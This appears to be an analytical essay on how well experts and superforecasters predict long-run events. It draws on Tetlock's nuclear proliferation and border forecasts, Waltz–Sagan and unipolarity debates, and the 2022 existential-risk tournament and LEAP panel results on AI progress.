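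Brier scores also worsened as forecasts looked further ahead, by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons. Part of this increase has nothing to do with skill, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, so even the base-rate rule gets worse. The rule's error rose by 0.08 on both subjects, while the forecasters' average error rose by 0.04 on nuclear weapons and 0.09 on borders. On borders, then, the forecasters did not improve relative to the rule at longer range, and the drop in AUC confirms that they found distant changes harder to pick out.

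Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends and projected that forecasts about borders would stop beating a constant answer of 50% after just over 50 years, while the nuclear experts' forecasts would still beat it at 100 years. But the projection comes from a curve fitted to only three time horizons, and answering 50% is easy to beat when events are rare.

### How far to trust the result

The nuclear result is based on very few experts and even fewer outcomes. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and as few as three of them answered some of the 1988 questions. The statistical test that found an advantage for experts compared average scores on 126 combinations of country, year and horizon. Only ten of these came true, all involving India, Pakistan or North Korea. Pakistan's 1998 tests account for five of the ten, and they followed India's tests of the same year, so the ten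 represent closer to two episodes than ten. The experts may well have had real skill, but three countries are too few to establish how reliable it was.

The answer scale was also crude. Forecasters could answer only in multiples of 10%, from 0 to 100%, and the researchers told them to answer zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, because the squared gap between 0 and 4% is tiny, but it hides differences between small risks. On this scale, the 6% and 2% chances of a seizure of power in the previous section's example would have become 10% and zero.

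The zeros also make it hard to judge overconfidence. Every group looks well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically about five percentage points from actual frequencies. But that gap is an average over all the answers, most of which were zeros about countries where nothing happened, so it is little help in judging how far to trust an expert who says 90%.

Tetlock and colleagues picked variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they concede that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." A skeptic could say that the experts merely knew enough to rule out Brazil and Sweden as future nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts' lead survived when they counted only the hard cases, first using the three countries that went nuclear, then adding Iran, then Iraq, Syria and Libya.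 The first check is weak, since anyone who gave every country a high probability would do well on it. The wider sets are more convincing because they include countries that alarmed people but never tested a bomb.

Some of the flaws probably made the forecasts less accurate. Most people worked alone and finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, spending roughly a minute per country. Averaging their answers improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years, where individuals' errors were largest. More time and better methods might therefore have improved the scores, but nobody has yet repeated the exercise over 25 years.

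### Histories that nearly happened

History might easily have gone differently, so the researchers also rescored the forecasts as if certain events that nearly happened had occurred. They asked colleagues which alternative nuclear histories since 1997 had been at least moderately plausible, and the colleagues chose only a nuclear-armed Iran.

Counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 made the experts' lead slightly larger, because they had given Iran a 52% chance over 25 years, against 46% from non-experts. The researchers then imagined a wider arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired nuclear weapons. Everyone's scores became much worse, and the experts' lead shrank from about 0.03 to 0.02. The experts had given these additional countries lower chances than non-experts had, such as 6% against 14% for Saudi Arabia.

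The later reply puts this more strongly, saying that if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond", the experts' lead would "vanish fast". But the calculation for four countries doesn't eliminate the lead, so the chain reaction would have to include more countries. A nuclear war would have been enough to eliminate it, because the experts had thought one less likely than the non-experts did.

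Scores for the border forecasts were less sensitive to alternative outcomes. If Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had each won independence, scores would have worsened slightly, and experts and non-experts would still have scored about the same. Disputes over what had happened mattered about as much. The 25-year score for both groups was either 0.15 or 0.17, depending on whether the clashes between China and India count as a border change.

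The imagined arms race is the most relevant case for AI because one event in it changed the answers to several questions. If one AI developer seized power, that could likewise settle how many rivals remain, whether elections survive and who controls armies. A forecaster could then get a dozen questions right or wrong because of a single event, so the dozen results would be much weaker evidence of skill than they appear.

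### Why the bomb was easier to forecast than borders

Treisman (2024), one of three political scientists who tried to explain the results, points in *What is predictable?* to what he calls causal regularity, meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same outcome. As Tetlock and colleagues describe his argument, expertise helps most when regularity is moderate, because outsiders can also see an obvious pattern, and nobody can learn from earlier cases if every case is different.

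The spread of nuclear weapons is moderately hard to predict. A country needs certain materials, engineering, money and a government that wants the bomb enough to accept the consequences, and specialists can check these conditions one by one. Border changes are harder to predict because they have many unrelated causes, and someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about Sudan. On this view, how far ahead the forecast is matters less than people assume. Treisman's own research found that the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to predict over long periods than short ones.

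This explanation fits the data, but Treisman proposed it after the results were known, and it is based on only two subjects. To test it properly, researchers would need to rate the regularity of many subjects in advance and then see which ones experts forecast well. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a similar test for 2024 to 2049. They would give generalists a checklist of the conditions for acquiring nuclear weapons and see whether it lets them forecast as well as experts. They expect checklists to help less with forecasts about borders.

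Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suspects that the generalists went wrong by reasoning from a popular theory of world politics. The theory predicts that states that can build nuclear weapons eventually will, because no world government protects them and their allies may prove unreliable. In 1963 John F. Kennedy expected perhaps 25 or more nuclear powers, but sixty years later there were nine. The theory leaves out domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of attack, all of which discouraged governments from building a bomb.

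Tetlock and colleagues checked this against eight countries that would be risks under the theory but never went nuclear. Non-experts gave higher probabilities than experts for all of them except Germany and Iran. For Japan, non-experts gave 10% and experts 5%. This supports Solingen's idea only weakly, because non-experts also gave higher probabilities than experts, 8% against 4%, for twelve other places that the theory did not single out. They gave lower probabilities than experts for the three countries that did go nuclear. The pattern would be much the same if non-experts simply knew less and so gave less extreme answers everywhere.

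Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, agrees that technical knowledge helps with forecasting nuclear programs, because outsiders underestimate how hard a bomb is to build. His larger complaint is that these are the wrong forecasts to score. He argues that a good theory makes predictions of the form "yes if this, no if that" rather than a flat yes or no. Tetlock and colleagues use Iran as an example. A government would like to know the chance that Iran builds a bomb, but it would be far more useful to know how easing sanctions or threatening an attack would change that chance.

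Poast's example is the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war. Many people count this as a failure, but Mearsheimer's first footnote said that the argument assumed the end of NATO. NATO grew instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". It would be safer to call it untested, since its condition was never met. Claims that many AI developers would be safer than one, or the reverse, are conditional in the same way, and most of them will also go untested.

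### Is AI power more like the bomb or like borders?

Some predictions in the AI debate closely resemble the nuclear questions because they concern who will have a certain capability by a certain date. One example is "Will at least six developers be within six months of the best model on January 1, 2030?" The causes also look fairly regular. A frontier developer needs huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so a specialist can rule out most candidates, just as a nuclear expert rules out a country with no weapons program. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might reproduce much of the nuclear experts' judgment: whether a country has a program, whether it feels mortally threatened, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or help could persuade it to stop. Somebody could write a similar list for AI, but it would need testing before anyone relied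 on it.

The resemblance has limits. Nuclear weapons were more than forty years old in 1988, and the way to build one had not changed much, whereas AI methods can change within months. The study was deliberately limited to subjects where change is slow. The candidates are also less stable in AI, where the leading developer of 2045 may not exist yet. Even the list of countries changed in nine years, because the 1997 group considered Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which were still part of the Soviet Union in 1988.

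Other AI questions seem more like questions about borders. Whether a government nationalizes its AI companies or two laboratories merge depends on particular leaders, laws and crises. If Treisman is right, specialists will have less of an advantage on such questions, and accuracy will fall off faster. This matters for forecasts of concentration because a single political decision could reduce many capable developers to one. A forecaster might correctly predict who can get enough chips but be wrong about who ends up in control.

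The long-range study is much less help in judging whether one arrangement is safer than another. Tetlock once mentioned Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever dominates AI this century "will dominate the world" as a prediction that people can monitor. They can observe who leads in AI and who is powerful, but that alone will not show whether the first caused the second. The study left out such causal claims, so its forecasters did not have to judge whether the world would be safer with three nuclear powers or thirty.

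The 1997 group estimated the chance of nuclear war over the next 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. These estimates had little or no relationship to their forecasts of how far the bomb would spread, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The people who feared war were those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile, and that belief was unrelated to how far they expected the bomb to spread. With only 34 people, the researchers could have missed a modest link. But these forecasters seem to have used one set of beliefs to judge who would get the weapons and another to judge how dangerous the weapons would be. Accurate forecasts of who would get the weapons would therefore be weak grounds for trusting their forecasts of the danger.

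## Were past predictions about concentrated power ever settled?

Long before AI, political scientists argued about how many actors should hold dangerous power. Since 1981 they have disputed whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. Around 1990, as the Cold War ended, they began to dispute whether the world is more stable when one country is far stronger than the rest. Both disputes are old enough for some predictions to have come true or failed.

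### Would more nuclear states mean less war?

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear war becomes less likely as more countries get the bomb, though most people assume the opposite. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that slow spread was better than either rapid spread or none.

Waltz argued that leaders with conventional weapons can talk themselves into expecting victory, and that they know their losses will be limited even if they are defeated. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped to win, although they believed their forces were about equal. Leaders who face nuclear weapons don't need careful estimates, because losing even one or two cities would outweigh anything they could gain. Waltz also expected weak nuclear states to be more cautious than strong ones. He thought highly unstable governments would rarely start a weapons program, because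 one takes years of steady administration.

Waltz accepted that "lesser states may one day fire some of their weapons," but he expected the great powers to stay out, which would limit the damage to one region. He gave no probability. His confidence seems to have grown over the decade, because *Nuclear myths and political realities* (Waltz, 1990) called nuclear weapons "in fact a tremendous force for peace."

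Another political scientist, Scott Sagan, argued against Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which reused the essay's title. Sagan argued that "more will be worse." He expected trouble from accidents, miscalculation or the biases of the organizations that run the weapons, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post on the debate. This is a serious objection because fear of retaliation restrains only people who are deciding whether to attack. It doesn't prevent a warning system from failing or a crew from misunderstanding an order, and each new nuclear state adds another organization that can make such mistakes.

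The blog post is too generous to Sagan when it calls the debate unfair because he needs to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could have happened even if no other country had built a bomb, so it wouldn't show that the spread of nuclear weapons was to blame. Waltz also allowed for a small nuclear war. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of a later edition of the book, reports that he expected a few well-chosen strikes to shock both sides into stopping. If that happened, both men could claim support for their views, Sagan from the strikes and Waltz from how quickly they ended.

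The later exchanges did little to narrow the disagreement. In 1995 Waltz argued that a nuclear Libya would be more cautious than a non-nuclear one, and in the later edition he made the same argument about Iraq. Neither country built a bomb, so neither prediction was tested. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* takes a third position, that fear of destruction cannot keep order permanently and nuclear states will have to learn to trust each other. Decades of peace don't count against this position, because fear could keep order for a long time and then fail.

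### How many countries built the bomb

Events have largely settled predictions about how far nuclear weapons would spread by the early twenty-first century. Kennedy's 1963 projection of 25 or more nuclear states was far above the nine that Tetlock and colleagues counted in 2023. Waltz did much better. In 1981 he counted seven, including India and Israel, and wrote that it would be surprising if the number doubled within the decade. He said Pakistan would probably be next. Pakistan and North Korea have since joined the list, and South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990. Waltz also wrote that there would "someday" be ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states. That hasn't happened, but he gave no date, so the forecast can't be marked wrong.

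The reason Kennedy's number was too high is harder to establish. Countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five years after he spoke. If fear of a world with 25 nuclear states helped produce the treaty, and the treaty worked, then the forecast failed partly because people believed it. Waltz doubted that policy deserved much credit. He cited an estimate that more than forty countries could build the bomb, and thought most of them held back for their own reasons. Solingen, by contrast, gives some credit to sanctions and threats of attack.

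Waltz correctly predicted that nuclear weapons would spread slowly, but this is weak evidence for his view of safety. Governments' hesitation to build a bomb doesn't show how they would behave once they had one. Because there was a net gain of only two nuclear states, nobody saw what he and Sagan disagreed about most, a world with eighteen or twenty-five of them, and such a small change gives little basis for judging whether more are better.

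Both sides could cite India and Pakistan, the one new pair of hostile neighbors with nuclear weapons. The two countries fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after their nuclear tests. The fighting stayed limited, as Waltz's argument implies, but he had also argued that nuclear weapons make war less frequent between countries that have them.

### Is one dominant country safer than several rivals?

Scholars call the world bipolar when two great powers stand above the rest, multipolar when three or more do, and unipolar when there is only one. Waltz thought two were safer than several, because each knows who its rival is and can judge the balance of strength without guessing what allies will do. But he also wanted more states to have nuclear weapons, so a preference for "few" or "many" depends on what people are counting.

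Mearsheimer shared this preference for two great powers. Two powers form only one pair that could go to war, while five form ten. He published his forecast about Europe, discussed in the previous section, twice in the summer of 1990. *Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer, 1990), written for other scholars, made the forecast conditional on both superpowers leaving Central Europe and NATO ceasing to function. *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (Mearsheimer, 1990), written for magazine readers, predicted that NATO would dissolve if the Cold War was really over.

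In *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that a multipolar world was decades away, that the United States had no rival, and that the world would be stable only if the United States used its power to make it stable. Waltz and another political scientist, Christopher Layne, expected American dominance to end soon, reasoning that other countries arm or form alliances against any state that becomes too strong. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne reviewed how that prediction had turned out.

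| Forecaster | Prediction | Stated confidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer, 1990, journal | Europe more prone to war if the superpowers leave and NATO dissolves | "Likely" | American forces stayed and NATO grew |
| Mearsheimer, 1990, magazine | NATO dissolves if the Cold War is really over | "Will" | NATO grew |
| Mearsheimer, 1990, magazine | More European countries get nuclear weapons | "Most probable" | None had by 2023 |
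| Krauthammer, 1990 | American dominance lasts three or four decades unless the economy fails | "Perhaps" | Disputed, because of China |
| Krauthammer, 1990 | Dramatic rise in the number of states with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | "A certainty" | At most two more nuclear states |
| Layne and Waltz, early 1990s | Several great powers quickly replace one | No probability in Layne's summary | Had not happened by 2006 |

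The forecasts in the table with the most confident wording did badly, but six forecasts by four people are too few to show a pattern. Krauthammer's "certainty" also covers three kinds of weapon, so a rise in chemical or biological weapons might make his forecast partly correct.

### Why scholars still disagree about the verdicts

Mearsheimer's forecast can look wrong, right or untested. Poast's defense, described in the previous section, is that the condition about NATO was never met. This defense works for the journal article's main argument but not for the magazine version, where the end of NATO was part of the forecast. Even in the journal article, a footnote said that Germany was "likely to reject the continued maintenance of NATO as we know it." Germany stayed in NATO, which by 1999 had added Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

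His broadest prediction has nevertheless come true in one sense. Mearsheimer said the next 45 years in Europe would probably be much more violent than the previous 45, in which he counted about 15,000 deaths in wars. The wars in Bosnia and Ukraine have each killed many more people than that. He had called civil war in Yugoslavia "a distinct possibility" and warned that Soviet forces might return to Eastern Europe after withdrawing. But as Poast points out, the major powers of Western and Central Europe did not fight each other. The wars in Bosnia and Ukraine also began while American forces were still in Europe, so they can't show what would have happened if those forces had left.

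Some of his contemporaries noticed how carefully he hedged. Van Evera called him "a qualified pessimist" in *Primed for Peace*. The qualifications were reasonable, since he urged humility and expected surprises, but because he gave no probabilities, they make it hard to say how wrong he was.

In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) graded the predictions he had made twelve years earlier. He admitted he had been wrong to expect a revival of American isolationism. He claimed success on American dominance, saying that thirty or forty years of it now seemed "rather modest," and on the danger from rogue states with weapons of mass destruction. He graded the weapons prediction too soon, just before the invasion of Iraq, which he called history's first war over such weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles there.

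The forecast of American dominance reaches its deadline between 2020 and 2030. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks (2023) argues that the world is still not multipolar because no third country comes close to the United States or China. This counts against predictions that several great powers would appear quickly. It doesn't settle whether American dominance is over, because that depends on whether China is now an equal. Krauthammer wrote that "coequal" powers would come in time but never said how to recognize one.

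Layne writes that he and Waltz were "obviously" wrong. He gives three explanations: other countries had reasons to side with the United States as well as to resist it, all the likely challengers had troubles at home, and a country that already dominates is harder to balance against than one still rising. These are plausible, but he offered them after the forecast had failed. He still thinks the reasoning was sound and that China's rise may be proving it right. But the theory can't predict how long a counterweight takes to form, as he concedes, so American dominance could not refute it however long it lasted.

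Scholars also dispute what counts as balancing. Traditionally it meant building up armed forces or alliances to stop a dominant state. Some scholars now include "soft balancing", in which countries use diplomacy, law and international institutions to restrain it. Layne adds "leash-slipping", in which allies that don't fear an attack build up their forces to act more independently. Under a broad enough definition, the failed forecast would count as successful.

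### History ran only once

Mearsheimer wrote in 1990 that the world was about to conduct "a vast test of the theories of war and peace." He named three theories that predicted a peaceful Europe even if the superpowers left: Europeans had learned that modern war was ruinous, they had prospered together through trade, and democracies do not fight each other. His own theory predicted trouble if the Americans went home. The Americans stayed, and in that case all four theories gave reason to expect peace among the western powers, so the peace that followed can't show which theory was right.

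Explanations of the Cold War peace were also hard to test. Waltz and Mearsheimer both attributed the peace after 1945 to nuclear weapons and the division of power between two superpowers. These changes came almost together, so no one could observe either alone. Mearsheimer admitted that he could not say precisely how much each had contributed. In the magazine version of his argument, he conceded that Europe had been multipolar until 1945, which left no earlier period of two dominant powers for comparison, and that his case rested "chiefly on deduction." The Soviet collapse in 1991 partly separated the two causes, because nuclear weapons remained while the division between two superpowers ended. The great powers still did not fight each other. This suggests that two superpowers were not essential to peace, but American dominance might have replaced them as a cause, or the world might have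 been lucky.

Luck is a bigger problem than it seems. The table shows how often a world with the same chance of nuclear war every year would avoid one for 35 years, and for 80. Waltz had roughly 35 years of evidence in 1981, and we now have roughly 80.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | 35 years without one | 80 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 92% |
| 1% | 70% | 45% |
| 3% | 34% | 9% |
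| 10% | 3% | 0.02% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for 80 years would be 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 92%, about twice as high. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, though they are strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year. Someone who began by thinking 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now put about 67% on 0.1%. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to make the lower figure twenty times better supported than the higher one.

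Over the next hundred years, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war gives a 63% chance of at least one, while a 0.1% annual risk gives about 10%. Even with a 1% annual risk, the world would have had a 70% chance of getting through 35 years without a nuclear war. Waltz found it odd that people expected an unhappy nuclear future after a happy nuclear past, but their expectation was consistent with such a short record.

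The record is even weaker evidence on whether the *spread* of nuclear weapons changed the risk. Suppose the risk was 0.5% a year until India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and that a follower of Sagan thinks it then doubled to 1%, while a follower of Waltz thinks it halved to 0.25%. The 28 quiet years since then had a probability of 75% on the first view and 93% on the second. They favor the follower of Waltz by only about five to four, even though the two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of four. The calculation also assumes that nothing else affecting the risk changed after 1998.

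Near misses are more common than wars, so they might add evidence. Mearsheimer used them against the theory that democracies keep the peace. France and Britain almost fought over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, so he suggested that the lack of wars between democracies might be due to chance. The same doubt applies to his own explanation of the Cold War. He noted that Europe had also avoided a major war from 1871 to 1914, almost as long as the Cold War, but thought the cases differed because relations got worse before 1914 and improved during the Cold War. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on judging how close a war came, and people with different theories disagree about that.

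### What carries over to AI

Some people in the AI debate make nuclear comparisons themselves. Ackerman invoked weapons of mass destruction, and the US-China commission invoked the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the standoff they propose between AI powers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear state dares to attack because the other could retaliate.

That last comparison fits in one respect, since a few strong rivals would restrain each other through fear, but in their proposal the threat is to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Waltz distinguished threatening to punish an attack from striking early to stop a rival from becoming strong, which he called preventive war. He credited threats of punishment with keeping the peace. Early strikes did occur in the nuclear age, and Mearsheimer gives the example of Israel using force to stop Iraq's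 nuclear program. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore weak evidence that a standoff based on sabotage would stay peaceful.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the weapon comparison and liken AI to electricity, a technology that becomes useful by spreading. If they are right, the number of nuclear states was never a good guide to how many actors should have advanced AI. The nuclear case is relevant if Ackerman is right, but even then it does not settle whether more holders would be more dangerous.

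## Does short-run accuracy show whose long-run view of AI to trust?

Forecasts about AI in 2100 can't be checked for decades. One possible shortcut is to give more weight to the long-run views of people who forecast well over a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament that can partly test this approach. The same people made forecasts for the next few years and for the rest of the century, and some of the short-run forecasts have now resolved.

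### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants worked with a team to refine their forecasts and written reasons. The organizers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasons. For dates after 2030, when payment for accuracy would come too late, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

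The table shows the median forecasts about AI. A catastrophe means AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. Extinction means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
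| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Only about 30 of them answered these questions, and they may not have been typical of their field. According to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction from AI.

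The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about dangers other than AI. They put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so some of the gap on AI probably reflects a general difference in how likely people think catastrophes are. It may also reflect who becomes an expert, since people who think something could end the world have more reason to study it.

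Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because the results for 2100 would come too late to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI becomes dangerous only when it is much more capable. The same participants also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run, which such a belief explains less easily.

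Several participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. Participants argued in writing, and one described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose replies often took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better format might have produced more agreement, but under this one the estimates of two capable groups still differed by a factor of eight, and there was no sign that more argument would resolve the disagreement.

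### What had happened by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three of these were about MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

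| AI result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts did better, but they too thought each result unlikely. All four misses had much the same cause, AI improving faster than people expected, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated mistakes would be.

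Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

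In both fields, the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did. This made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so which group looked better overall depended on the tournament's mix of AI and climate questions.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

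As in Tetlock's earlier research, however, individuals did not beat simple rules, in this case the no-change rule and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. The medians may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule. A median cancels errors that point in different directions, but it can't correct a mistake that most people share, such as expecting AI to improve too slowly.

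### Accurate forecasters did not favor one side

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters did not mostly give low estimates of AI risk, which would have been a reason to worry less, or high ones, which would have been a reason to worry more.

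With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15, and about ±0.36 for the 30 or so AI experts alone. The accuracy scores are also noisy, because a forecaster can easily get lucky on 38 questions. Suppose, as an invented example, that lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest, and that the true correlation between skill and estimates of AI risk is −0.3. Luck would shrink the observed correlation to −0.3 × √0.25 = −0.15, which a study of this size would miss about half the time.

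The correlation could also be zero even if accuracy and people's estimates were related. For example, the least accurate people might have given either very high or very low estimates, while the most accurate gave middling ones. The institute also compared the median estimates of the most and least accurate quarters of participants, but in this example those medians could be identical too.

The result supports the conclusion that a participant's score so far is little reason to move toward either side's long-run view. It doesn't show whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over eighty, because nobody knows yet whose long-run forecasts are right.

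Another reason to expect a weak link is that people with opposing long-run views can make the same short-run forecasts. The tournament's organizers found that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions. Where their forecasts matched, the outcomes can't favor either group's long-run view.

Whether the best forecasters think the risk from AI is low may depend on which contest is used to identify them. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that several groups and individuals with outstanding results in another forecasting contest put the risk higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter admitted that this sample was small and was picked partly because it stood out.

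The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The organizers also plan to compare forecasters' accuracy on questions that resolved by 2024 with their accuracy on the 2030 and 2050 questions. That would directly test whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, although the 2050 comparison is more than twenty years away.

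### A panel that forecasts every month

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which collects new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys. The surveys let researchers see how people change their minds and will eventually produce far more resolved questions about AI than the 2022 tournament did.

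The white paper reports that about half of the total variation in forecasts comes from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts, and about half from disagreement between experts. For example, suppose two experts forecast AI's share of American electricity use in 2030. One expects 4% and the other 10%, each with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance within each forecast is 3² = 9. Each forecast is also 3 points from their average of 7%, so the variance between them is 9 as well. The total variance is 18, which gives a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Anyone who asked only one expert would see a standard deviation of 3 points and underestimate the uncertainty.

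Choosing forecasters by profession doesn't settle whose view to trust. In the first three surveys, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, though individuals within each group disagreed widely.

In April and May 2026 the panel returned to one of its first questions, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised their forecast by more than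 one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, although nobody was paid to persuade anyone. News about AI may have brought the groups closer together, which four months of argument in 2022 did not do. But the question was about the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that the groups now agree about the danger.

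Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts in 2022, but in the 2026 survey they expected two milestones sooner. They predicted that by 2028 AI would complete tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, on a benchmark run by the research group METR. Experts predicted 2030. Superforecasters' median year for the arrival of AGI was 2047, and experts' was 2050.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

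The panel's early forecasts, like those of 2022, underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of only 15 problems, so one lucky answer would have raised its score by almost seven points. Even so, the median expert had not expected that score for another five years.

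In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to expect what those leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months.

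The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The LEAP panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That forecast looks much better, but it still suggests that many expected a longer wait.

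Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, despite being more bullish than most. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had given only a 7% chance of the breakthrough in mathematics by the end of 2027. One explanation Todd offers is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the new pace and the old one.

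This comparison is informative, but it is less rigorous than a tournament. Todd chose which forecasts to include and mostly compared central estimates with outcomes, without computing a score for each group. Many of the questions are also related, because better models raise both test scores and company revenue. Forecasters were not too cautious about everything, since most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

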